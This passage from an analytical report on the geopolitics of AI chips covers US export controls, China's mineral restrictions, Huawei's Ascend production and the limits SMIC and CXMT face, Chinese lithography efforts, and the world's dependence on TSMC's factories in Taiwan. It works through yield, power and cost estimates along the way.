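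A slow reply proves less, since congestion or a roundabout cable route could also cause it. The method fails if somebody extracts the secret key and answers from another machine, and it needs trusted servers near the declared locations. It also does not show who is using the chip. A Chinese company renting H200s in Johor would pass every check, and the remote-access rule addresses that separate problem.

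Nvidia has built optional software that lets customers track their chips in a similar way, but it opposes any built-in "kill switch" that could disable a chip remotely. Attackers might find and use such a switch. Mandatory tracking could also give Beijing another reason to keep American chips out, as its complaint about backdoors in the H20 suggests.

### China's controls on minerals

China retaliates mainly by restricting exports of materials whose supply it dominates. It produces nearly all of the world's newly refined gallium, most of the germanium and around 90% of the refined rare earths. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024, a day after the US added a large group of Chinese chip companies to its export blacklist, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US. In April 2025, it also began requiring licences for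 seven rare earths in response to US tariffs.

| Material | Uses in making chips and AI hardware |
|---|---|
| Gallium | Power-conversion chips, radio chips and lasers for optical links; ion beams for examining and repairing prototype chips |
| Germanium | Silicon-germanium layers in advanced transistors; optical fibre |
| Antimony | Changing the conductivity of some silicon wafers; flame retardants in circuit boards |
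| Yttrium (a rare earth) | Coatings that protect the inside of plasma etching machines |
| Dysprosium and terbium (rare earths) | Heat-resistant magnets for motors in factory equipment |

Of these materials, germanium is the most closely tied to the processor itself. TSMC makes the gate-all-around transistors of its N2 process by growing alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then etching away the silicon-germanium to leave thin sheets of silicon for the gate to surround. Gallium matters less for an accelerator's own circuits than for the power supplies and optical links around it.

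Chip factories need only small amounts of these materials, so they can keep stocks and pay high prices. The 2024 ban also applied only to the United States, while most advanced chips come from Taiwan and South Korea. It was therefore more a warning than a serious constraint on accelerator production. Rare earths give China more leverage because carmakers and arms manufacturers depend on them too, and a shortage quickly stops assembly lines outside the AI industry.

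China made its most forceful use of rare-earth export controls in October 2025. It announced licence requirements for five more rare earths and for many foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It would also review case by case any exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, wherever the factory was. In controlling foreign-made goods, China copied the US, whose rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff the next day.

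### The truces

Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, settled that confrontation in South Korea three weeks later. China suspended the October rules for a year and, soon afterwards, its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The United States lowered tariffs and suspended a new rule extending its blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. China's licensing requirements of April 2025 stayed in force, so it could still slow shipments without announcing a new measure.

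Within six weeks, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China. He may have intended this partly as a concession to Beijing, but Huang had also lobbied for it for months, and Beijing's reluctance to accept the chips suggests that they were not one of its central demands. Chinese officials seem to care more about stopping new restrictions than about buying last-generation accelerators.

The November 2026 rule tested the truce again. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, and spoke warmly but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures. China's suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to expire later that month, and the deadline for extending the wider truce was 10 January,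 according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said Beijing saw divisions within the US administration behind the latest curbs and needed to "negotiate night and day" with the administration's friendlier members before the G20 summit in Miami in December.

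## Huawei and China's attempt to build its own AI chips

Beijing can keep turning away Nvidia's H200 only if Chinese companies eventually make enough accelerators of their own. Huawei, best known for phones and telecoms equipment, is the leading Chinese designer of these chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips will together have less than 4% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia makes that year.

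Even that output depends on foreign parts. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main chip in 2025, used processor dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung and SK hynix. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (RAND, 2025) reports that TSMC made about 3 million dies for a Chinese company acting as Huawei's proxy, in breach of US export rules. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stocks of foreign parts in 2026. After that, it will depend on the foundry SMIC, Chinese memory makers and any smuggled parts it can get.

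### Printing chips without EUV machines

SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so it prints its finest patterns with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV. Its best DUV machines use immersion, in which water between the lens and the wafer sharpens the image. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) explains that one exposure is enough for a 28-nanometre-class chip. To reach 7 nanometres, engineers must use multipatterning, which builds up a single layer in several passes.

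Suppose one exposure can print lines no closer than 80 nanometres apart, but the design needs a line every 20. Engineers can print every fourth line, shift the pattern by 20 nanometres and repeat the process until all the lines are there. Each of the four passes takes machine time, and a slight misalignment can ruin the layer. If 20 of a chip's 60 layers need four passes, and each extra pass spoils 0.5% of the chips, then:

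- exposures per wafer: 40 + 20 × 4 = 120, instead of 60
- chips that survive the 60 extra passes: 0.995^60 ≈ 74%

The same machines finish half as many wafers, and the factory gets only 0.5 × 0.74, or 37%, as many good chips.

Multipatterning also has limits. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead through 2030.

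SMIC does not publish its yields, the share of dies that work. SemiAnalysis called them poor in 2025, especially for dies as large as the Ascend's. A common approximation shows why size matters:

yield ≈ e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

The 910C's dies are about 6.65 square centimetres each, and 26% of them would work if there were 0.2 defects per square centimetre. The newer Ascend 950 uses two smaller dies of about 4 square centimetres each, and 45% of dies that size would work at the same defect density. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose the smaller dies for this reason.

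Poor yields probably do not limit Ascend production, however. A wafer holds about 140 of the smaller dies, so a 45% yield gives 63 good ones, enough for 31 chips. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would need about 34,000 wafers. According to SemiAnalysis, SMIC was due to have advanced capacity of nearly 50,000 wafers a month in 2025. Even at half the assumed yield, six weeks of production would be enough, although Huawei's phone processors are made in the same factories.

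### Chinese memory

Memory is the tighter limit. Before the United States restricted HBM sales in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to mass-produce HBM, and a smaller company, XMC, makes about a tenth as much in Epoch AI's model. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for 2026, with Nvidia's B300 (Blackwell Ultra) for comparison.

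| Chip | Computing power (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 3.2 | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 1.6 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 4.0 | Chinese HBM for 240,000, smuggled HBM for the rest | 320,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 8.0 | SK hynix, Samsung and Micron | Part of Nvidia's 5.9 million |

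By this measure the 950 is weaker than the older 910C, which has much more silicon. The 950 adds support for 4-bit numbers, but the B300 processes them nearly seven times as fast. Huawei compares better on memory bandwidth. If a 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, and a B300 costs $40,000, they offer the same bandwidth per dollar. That matters for decode, which usually depends on memory speed.

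Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, which needs less bandwidth, so it could save its scarce HBM for the 950DT. Half of Huawei's 2026 output therefore needs no HBM.

CXMT is expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis expects the wafers it devotes to HBM to rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI uses these figures to compare the computing power Nvidia can produce with what Huawei could produce using only Chinese HBM. Its model multiplies Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM by its advantage in computing power per gigabyte:

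- 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Chinese memory makers close most of the gap in supply, but Nvidia's chips pull further ahead over the same period. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's.

### Controls on chipmaking machines

SMIC and CXMT need machines from three countries. ASML in the Netherlands dominates lithography. American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA lead in depositing, etching and inspecting layers. Japan's Tokyo Electron leads in coating wafers with the light-sensitive material used in lithography.

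In 2018, the United States began pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales to China, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of American equipment to advanced Chinese chip factories. Japan added export controls on 23 kinds of equipment in July 2023. That September, the Netherlands began requiring export licences for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines, and it extended the requirement to older models a year later.

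These rules came too late to stop SMIC from building a large advanced business, and they left gaps. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that SMIC and CXMT had received tens of billions of dollars' worth of tools. The two companies were still buying chemicals and materials that only foreign suppliers make.

The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would restrict sales of immersion DUV machines to China and support for machines already there, and would give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits*. The limits on support could matter more, because a lack of spare parts and servicing would gradually reduce what SMIC's existing machines can produce, while a ban on new machines would limit only its expansion.

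European governments object to the reach of the U.S. chip export control bill. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch opposition at a meeting on 30 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Xinhua is Chinese state media, but it was relaying a Politico report and quoted the officials by name. The EU's trade chief, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". ASML and its German suppliers, the lens maker Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf, would lose sales.

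### China's own lithography machines

Chinese companies are already competitive in some equipment, particularly for etching and deposition, but lithography is much harder. In July 2026 a state-backed company in Shanghai moved immersion DUV machines from prototypes to limited production, as Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. SMIC, CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong were due to receive the first machines by the end of the year. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that China would reach commercial scale in the mid-2030s.

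The news surprised investors, and ASML's shares fell by more than 7% in a day. But the news does not yet refute the forecast, which was about production at commercial scale. In *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, James (2026) puts Chinese production at five machines a year, against 130 for ASML. The machines may not be fully Chinese either. In *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, Stanciuc (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the leading Chinese machine, from a supplier Huawei funds, uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML.

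China's EUV work is at an earlier stage. In early 2025, a team of former ASML engineers finished a prototype that fills most of a factory floor, according to Daily Sabah. It produces EUV light but had made no working chips by August 2026. TechSpot reports that the official target for the first chips is 2028, but says people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

In October 2026 a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, presented an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts and, by its own account, 90% Chinese components. The source is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML's current machines use about 500 watts. At 15 watts, each exposure would take about 33 times as long, so a factory could print very few wafers.

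Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suspects that the announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are futile. Ahn has yet to hear of mass production using a DUV machine that China announced years ago. If the new DUV machines work well at SMIC, that precedent will be less discouraging, but EUV also requires mirrors and light sources that DUV does not.

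### What one of China's largest data centers contains

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, or about 7% of the figure they use for Colossus 2. The share is closer to 5% if Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the figure given in the first section. Only two of the other Chinese sites they examined are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

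Cottier and Bye counted rooftop cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much heat the buildings could shed, and therefore how much power the chips inside could use. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips were available when each building opened. They estimated a total of about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. The 90% confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and even the upper end is about 12% of their figure for Colossus 2.

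This is still a lot of computing power. Horinger could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 72 days if its chips had the same utilization as those in the first section's example. The shortage is therefore more likely to limit how many runs and experiments Chinese developers can carry out while also serving users than to prevent a single large run.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Horinger's computing equipment draws 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips draws about 140 kilowatts, or 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so Huawei's equipment needs about 2.6 times as much power for the same nominal computing performance.

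But electricity is cheap in parts of China, at about $56 per megawatt-hour in 2025. At that price, running the equipment for a year costs:

170 megawatts × 8,760 hours × $56 ≈ $83 million

That is just over 1% of what the data center cost to build, which Epoch AI estimates at $6.4 billion. Inefficient chips are a much smaller problem for a country with spare electricity than for an American company waiting for a grid connection.

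### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Suppose a chip does a third of a rival's work at half the power. Matching the rival takes three chips, which together use 1.5 times the power, if none of them is ever idle. If they spend a quarter of their time waiting for data, Huawei needs four chips to do the work of three, and they use twice the rival's power.

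CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system that fills 16 racks, is a real case. It links 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. Their computing power in H100-equivalents is:

- CloudMatrix: 384 × 0.76 ≈ 292
- Nvidia's rack of B200s: 72 × 2.5 = 180

Huawei's CloudMatrix cluster has about 1.6 times the computing power of Nvidia's GB200 system on paper, but it draws about four times as much electricity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. It therefore uses about 2.5 times as much energy per operation.

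Huawei planned to ship a much larger system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, at the end of 2026. It connects up to 8,192 chips, but not all equally well. Each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight groups. Data for a distant chip must pass through several shared links, whereas all 72 chips in Nvidia's rack can communicate at full speed at once. The SuperPoD suits mixture-of-experts models because these mostly require chips to exchange short messages. Huawei has not published measurements of how well it handles heavier traffic.

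Linking chips lets Huawei use China's plentiful electricity to make up for slow processors. It does not ease the shortage of parts, because Huawei needs four chips, each with its own memory and packaging, to do the work of one Nvidia chip.

### DeepSeek's live traffic

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek disclosed that its V4.1 Flash model was serving substantial live traffic on Ascend 950 chips, and released the code. In a two-hour sample, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens of input. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received about 138 tokens per second.

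Those are good speeds for a commercial service, but the wait was short partly because DeepSeek had already processed most of the input in earlier requests and cached the results. If 95% of a request came from the cache, the chips had to process only 4,900 new tokens. DeepSeek did not disclose how many chips it used or what share of its traffic they handled.

The report is consistent with Epoch AI's low estimate of China's total computing power. DeepSeek's figures show that Huawei's Ascend chips work well enough for a demanding customer, while Horinger shows how few exist. DeepSeek has good reason to tune its software closely to Huawei's hardware because it cannot easily buy enough Nvidia chips.

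Training is harder. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI describes Chinese chip software in general as bug-prone and poorly documented.

The delivery company Meituan says it has since trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. If each chip matched a 910C, the cluster would have the computing power of 38,000 H100s, enough to complete even a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five months. The difficulty is keeping so many chips working together for that long, so a detailed account of failures and idle time would be more convincing than the size of the model.

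### What AI-assisted design can recover

The best-known Chinese work on automated chip design is QiMeng, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. For its first processor, announced in 2023, the researchers gave a program examples of a RISC-V processor's inputs and outputs instead of a written design. The program started with a rough version of the logic and refined it, splitting the problem by one input bit after another, until the circuit matched the examples, which took about five hours. The researchers had the chip manufactured in a 65-nanometre process, and it ran Linux at roughly the speed of an Intel 80486SX from 1991. They compare a 2025 successor to Arm's Cortex-A53, a phone processor core from 2012.

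QiMeng is an impressive example of automation, particularly because its first design became a working chip. But its designs are small general-purpose processors, and a 65-nanometre process avoids the manufacturing problems that Huawei faces.

Nova Silicon, a startup, wants to organise many AI agents like the staff of a design company. *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design* (Li, 2026) uses transistor sizing as an example. Even five transistors, each with a width and a length, give ten quantities to choose. Testing every combination of ten values for each quantity would take 10 billion simulations, but a language model with some knowledge of physics can rule out most combinations in advance. The paper predicts that autonomous design will be tens to hundreds of times faster than design that involves people, but it presents no chip and no measurements.

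AI-assisted design can do little about SMIC's low transistor density. OpenAI's models made some of Jalapeño's circuits about 10% smaller. If Huawei achieved the same across a whole chip, SMIC's 113 million transistors per square millimetre would do the work of about 126 million, still little more than half of TSMC's 224 million. To close the gap by design alone, Huawei would need circuits that do the same work with half the transistors, and Nvidia could adopt the same improvements.

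Huawei's longer-term plan, LogicFolding, is to stack layers of circuits. Two layers would roughly match the density of TSMC's current process for a given footprint, but would need twice as much processed silicon. The first Ascend chip to use LogicFolding is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack denser layers of its own.

Better design can help more when it changes what a chip needs. The 950PR is the clearest example, because dividing inference between two kinds of chip let Huawei build 750,000 accelerators without HBM. There is no evidence that AI made that decision, but design agents could help architects look for similar ones. Better software may help even more, since Epoch AI notes that the choice of inference software alone can change the speed of identical hardware more than tenfold. AI agents that write good low-level code, as OpenAI's did for Jalapeño, could therefore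 improve Huawei's immature software more than Nvidia's. Neither approach would let SMIC print finer lines or CXMT make more HBM.

### Whether the controls have worked

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that the export controls have held China back and should stay. It expects China's shortage to worsen as demand grows, and calculates that 3 million H200s would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. SMIC's lack of EUV machines and Huawei's small share of world output support this view.

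Others think the controls have hastened China's self-sufficiency by giving Chinese suppliers guaranteed customers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the restrictions to faster Chinese chip production and to models that use less computing power. In 2025, a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei's production has grown from 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 to about 1.5 million in 2026.

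That growth is weaker evidence of self-sufficiency than it seems. About a third of the 2026 chips use foreign HBM, and many earlier chips contained dies made by TSMC. If CXMT supplies all the memory for the 950PR, about 990,000 chips will have Chinese memory, and together they will have roughly 2% of the computing power of Nvidia's output.

Both views can be true at different times. The controls reduce the computing power China has now, but they also send customers to Huawei, SMIC and CXMT, which may increase it later. China's output in 2027 should be informative, because the foreign stockpiles will be gone. If Ascend production falls, the controls were limiting production more than the recent totals suggested. If CXMT meets its targets and SMIC runs new production lines on Chinese lithography machines, self-sufficiency is arriving sooner than most forecasters expected.

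Even rapid progress would not prove that the controls caused it. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, well before most of the controls, and it came to dominate solar panels and batteries without comparable foreign restrictions. A better test would compare Chinese suppliers' progress in restricted chipmaking equipment with their progress in equipment of similar difficulty that foreign companies could still sell freely. If they gained ground much faster in the restricted equipment, the controls probably helped them. If the pace was similar, the controls probably added little to a policy that China was already pursuing.

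## Taiwan and the concentration of advanced chipmaking

No company other than TSMC, in China or elsewhere, can make the best AI chips in large numbers. Most of TSMC's advanced factories are in Taiwan, which China claims and which has frequent earthquakes. American controls on chip sales to China work only as long as those factories keep running.

### How concentrated the supply is

TSMC took a record 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These figures include cheap chips for cars and appliances, so they understate TSMC's lead in advanced chips. The Council on Foreign Relations puts TSMC's share of leading-edge production at around 90%.

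Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking vary. The Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* gives 92% for logic chips of 10 nanometres and smaller, whereas Bloomberg Economics (2026) gives 62% for the most advanced logic chips, based on factory capacity in 2024. The lower figure is probably the better guide to laptops and phones, since Intel and Samsung also have advanced factories outside Taiwan. But those factories make few of the leading AI accelerators. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) wrote in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that Taiwan produced virtually all of these accelerators.

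ASML's position is even stronger, because it has no competitor in EUV lithography. Its machines make EUV light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, and they focus it with mirrors that only Zeiss can make to the required precision. ASML needed about two decades to turn the idea into a production machine, and its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up. However, the world could survive an interruption at ASML for longer than one at TSMC, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they have until they ran out of spare parts. New factories would be affected first.

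### Why rivals have not caught up

TSMC's capital spending could reach $64 billion in 2026 (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*). That is about five times the 2025 revenue of Samsung's foundry business, which was $12.6 billion according to TrendForce figures relayed by the industry writer Daniel Nenni. Samsung can draw on its memory profits, but a foundry that relied on its own revenue could not match TSMC's spending.

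Money alone does not produce a good yield. An advanced process has more than a thousand steps, and engineers find out which ones cause defects by making and inspecting very large numbers of wafers. TSMC makes the most wafers, so it learns fastest. The yield formula used earlier for Huawei's chips shows how much this matters for accelerators. Suppose TSMC has 0.1 defects per square centimetre and a rival has 0.3:

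- phone processor, 1 square centimetre: 90% of TSMC's dies work, and 74% of the rival's
- large accelerator, 8 square centimetres: 45% of TSMC's dies work, and 9% of the rival's

The rival could sell phone chips by cutting its price by about a fifth. For accelerators, it would get only a fifth as many good dies from each wafer, and no reasonable discount could make up for that.

Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But the products were a laptop processor and a phone processor, which use much smaller dies than an accelerator does. Samsung was still trying mainly to improve its 2-nanometre yield, according to Counterpoint Research, and it had already lost customers over low yields at 3 nanometres. TSMC can charge roughly 50% more for a 2-nanometre wafer than for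 a 3-nanometre one.

Customers also have to trust a foundry with their designs and their launch dates. Samsung and Intel sell chips that compete with those of potential customers, while TSMC sells no chips of its own design. A designer that chooses an unproven foundry may lose a year of sales if the yield is too low, so most wait for another company to go first. The foundry then lacks the large orders it needs to improve.

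### What stops first in a disruption

A blockade of Taiwan would stop chip exports first. The factories could keep working for a while, but Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. Natural gas generates almost half its electricity, and in 2025 the island could store only about 11 days' supply of gas. The government would have to ration power within weeks unless tankers got through, and chemicals from Japan and elsewhere would also run short. Bloomberg Economics expects the world's chip inventories to run out within weeks. If the factories had stood idle, exports could take months to resume after the blockade ended, partly because a wafer spends about three months in an advanced factory.

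An earthquake stops the most delicate machines within seconds and breaks some of the wafers inside them. The damage has been modest so far. After the magnitude-7.2 earthquake of April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its machines running again within 10 hours and estimated its losses at about NT$3 billion (roughly $90 million). A smaller earthquake nearer its southern factories in January 2025 cost more, about NT$5.3 billion. TSMC's main sites are spread along the west coast, so a single earthquake is unlikely to disable them all. The worst case is the loss of many EUV machines. ASML sold 44 of them in 2024, and at that rate replacing 20 would take its entire output for more than five months.

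A power failure can do a lot of harm to a chip factory in minutes, because pumps, furnaces and air filters all have to run continuously. In June 2019 a 13-minute power cut hit a flash-memory complex in Yokkaichi, Japan, and its owners needed about a month to restore normal output. TSMC has backup power for its critical equipment, but not enough to run whole factories for long. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) gives TSMC's March 2026 target for 3-nanometre capacity as 165,000 wafers a month. At three months per wafer, nearly 500,000 would be in progress at once. If a failure ruined a tenth of them, TSMC would lose about 50,000 wafers, or nine days of 3-nanometre production.

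| Disruption | What stops first | How long stocks last | Likely recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | Exports, then electricity and materials | Weeks | Months after it ends |
| Earthquake | Delicate machines and the wafers in them | Usually long enough | Days or weeks; much longer if EUV machines are lost |
| Power failure | Every process without backup power | Usually long enough | Days to about a month |

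During the 2026 shortage, buyers were taking accelerators as fast as TSMC could package them, so even nine lost days would have delayed at least one data center.

### Companies with chips and companies without them

AI companies could keep training models and serving users through any of these events with the accelerators they already had. Suppose one developer has 1 million chips, and a second has 200,000 and expects to catch up within a year because it has 800,000 more on order. If deliveries stop and 5% of chips fail during that year, the first ends it with 950,000 and the second with 190,000. A halt in supply would therefore favour whoever was ahead when it began. Anyone who rented chips would probably face much higher prices when their contracts ended.

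Developers that own their chips would still progress more slowly than planned if deliveries stopped. If efficiency kept improving at the rate Epoch AI measured, a developer with 5% fewer chips could do about 1.7 times as much agent work after a year without deliveries, compared with 4.6 times when new chips were arriving. Owning chips would not protect a developer from a financial crisis. Many AI companies depend on investors to pay for electricity and staff, and Bloomberg Economics warns that a crisis over Taiwan could cause a market crash and a slump in investment.

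### Estimates of the economic loss

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost $10.6 trillion in its first year. The table shows the estimated change in economic output.

| | War | One-year blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | −40% | −12.5% |
| China | −11% | −8.9% |
| United States | −6.6% | −3.2% |
| World | −9.6% | −5.3% |

The model assumes that an industry's production falls by the same percentage as its chip supply. In a blockade, output of smartphones and similar electronics falls by 60%, and output of cars and home electronics by 30%. The war scenario adds an end to all trade between the United States and China, damage to shipping across the region, and a shock to financial markets about as large as the one after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

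Other estimates for a blockade are much lower than Bloomberg's 5.3%, or about $5.9 trillion. The Institute for Economics and Peace puts the cost at $2.7 trillion, according to Vision of Humanity, although its $10 trillion figure for a full conflict is close to Bloomberg's. The research firm Rhodium Group found that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, according to Fox Business' *Blockade of Taiwan by China could cost world economy over $2 trillion*. Rhodium calls its estimate conservative and partial because it leaves out sanctions, military escalation and knock-on effects.

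These numbers are not forecasts. Bloomberg Economics assumes a year-long blockade for simplicity and expects a real one to end much sooner. But its 62% figure for lost advanced chips is too low for AI accelerators, so the harm to AI companies could exceed the averages.

### TSMC's plants in Arizona

TSMC plans to spend $265 billion in Arizona. At a ceremony on 4 December 2026, President Trump put the total at $365 billion, but the company told Reuters its commitment had not changed (*TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*, 2026). The table combines details from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026).

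| Arizona plant | Process | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First | N4 (4 nm) | Volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | N3 (3 nm) | Machines due to arrive from late 2026; volume production in the second half of 2027 |
| Third | N2 and A16 | Machines due from September 2027; volume production by the end of the decade |
| Fourth | N2 or later | Site preparation under way in July 2026 |
| Fifth | N2 or later | Groundbreaking in December 2026; no production date |
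| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction |

According to the City of Phoenix, the first plant's yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, which resolves one doubt about making advanced chips in America. The plant can make dies for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but not for Nvidia's Rubin or OpenAI's Jalapeño, which use a 3-nanometre process that the second plant will not offer in volume until late 2027.

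Nvidia still depends on Taiwan even for the Blackwell dies made in Arizona. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick point out that chips made in Arizona must go back to Taiwan for advanced packaging until TSMC can do it in the United States. Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) reports that the packaging plants should open by 2028. Until then, a blockade of Taiwan would leave most of the accelerator dies from Phoenix unpackaged, although other companies could package some of them.

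TSMC is also still expanding in Taiwan. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) reports that the company is turning the small city of Taibao into one of the world's largest chip-packaging bases. The Taiwanese government wants the newest processes to stay on the island, according to *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (Focus Taiwan, 2026). TSMC aims to start volume production of its A14 process in 2028 but has given no date for A14 in Arizona. The United States will probably get each process a few years after Taiwan, which would still be much better than having none.

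### Subsidies, tariffs and the trade agreement

The American government began with subsidies, awarding TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants under the CHIPS Act of 2022, a small sum compared with $265 billion. The Trump administration has relied more on tariffs. In January 2026 it put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, with exceptions for some uses (EY, 2026). The most important exception covers chips for American data centers. Because of it, $143.2 billion worth of computer processing units entered the country largely untaxed in the first half of the year, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026).

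A government review might remove the exception. The review was due on 1 July, but officials had not published it by late August (Stan, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, 2026). In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said companies that produce in the United States would not pay the coming chip tariffs and others should expect to (Yonhap, *Lutnick*, 2026).

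Taiwan has negotiated better terms in advance. Its companies promised at least $250 billion of investment in the United States, and its government promised credit guarantees of the same size. In return, companies that build American factories can import some chips free of these tariffs, under terms set out in the US Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*. During construction the allowance is 2.5 times the planned capacity, and afterwards it is 1.5 times the new capacity. For a plant that will make 20,000 wafers a month, this means:

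- during construction: 50,000 imported wafers
- after completion: 20,000 American wafers + 30,000 imported wafers = 50,000

The company can sell the same amount tariff-free in the United States at both stages, but the imported share falls from 100% to 60%. The agreement therefore reduces American dependence on Taiwan but does not come close to ending it. It also gives TSMC a reason to keep announcing new American plants, since each one comes with a new allowance.

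### Intel, Samsung and Rapidus

Intel has the most political support of TSMC's rivals. In August 2025 the American government took a stake of about 10% in the company, and Intel makes its most advanced chips in Arizona. But it was not among the ten largest foundries in figures for late 2025. Mark Lapedus, in *TSMC Gains Foundry Share But Others Lose Ground*, mentioned reports that Intel had won some work from Apple and Nvidia, but he expected its foundry business to keep losing money for the foreseeable future.

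Samsung has advanced factories in South Korea and is building one in Taylor, Texas, where it agreed in 2025 to make AI chips for Tesla under a $16.5 billion contract. The order gives Samsung a demanding customer, which it has lacked, and its engineers can learn from making Tesla's chips. But Bloomberg Economics expects that a war over Taiwan would shrink South Korea's economy by 23%, and only the Texas plant would be far from the fighting.

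Japan's government and several large Japanese companies founded Rapidus in 2022, and it is starting almost from nothing. It made its first working 2-nanometre transistors in July 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027. It licenses its technology from IBM, which no longer runs chip factories, so Rapidus has to learn high-volume production by itself. Making small batches of unusual chips quickly is a more realistic goal for this decade than making millions of accelerators.

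If TSMC's Taiwanese factories stopped at the end of 2026, these companies could keep some phones, laptops and servers in production but could not replace the lost accelerators.

### Whether dependence on Taiwan deters an attack

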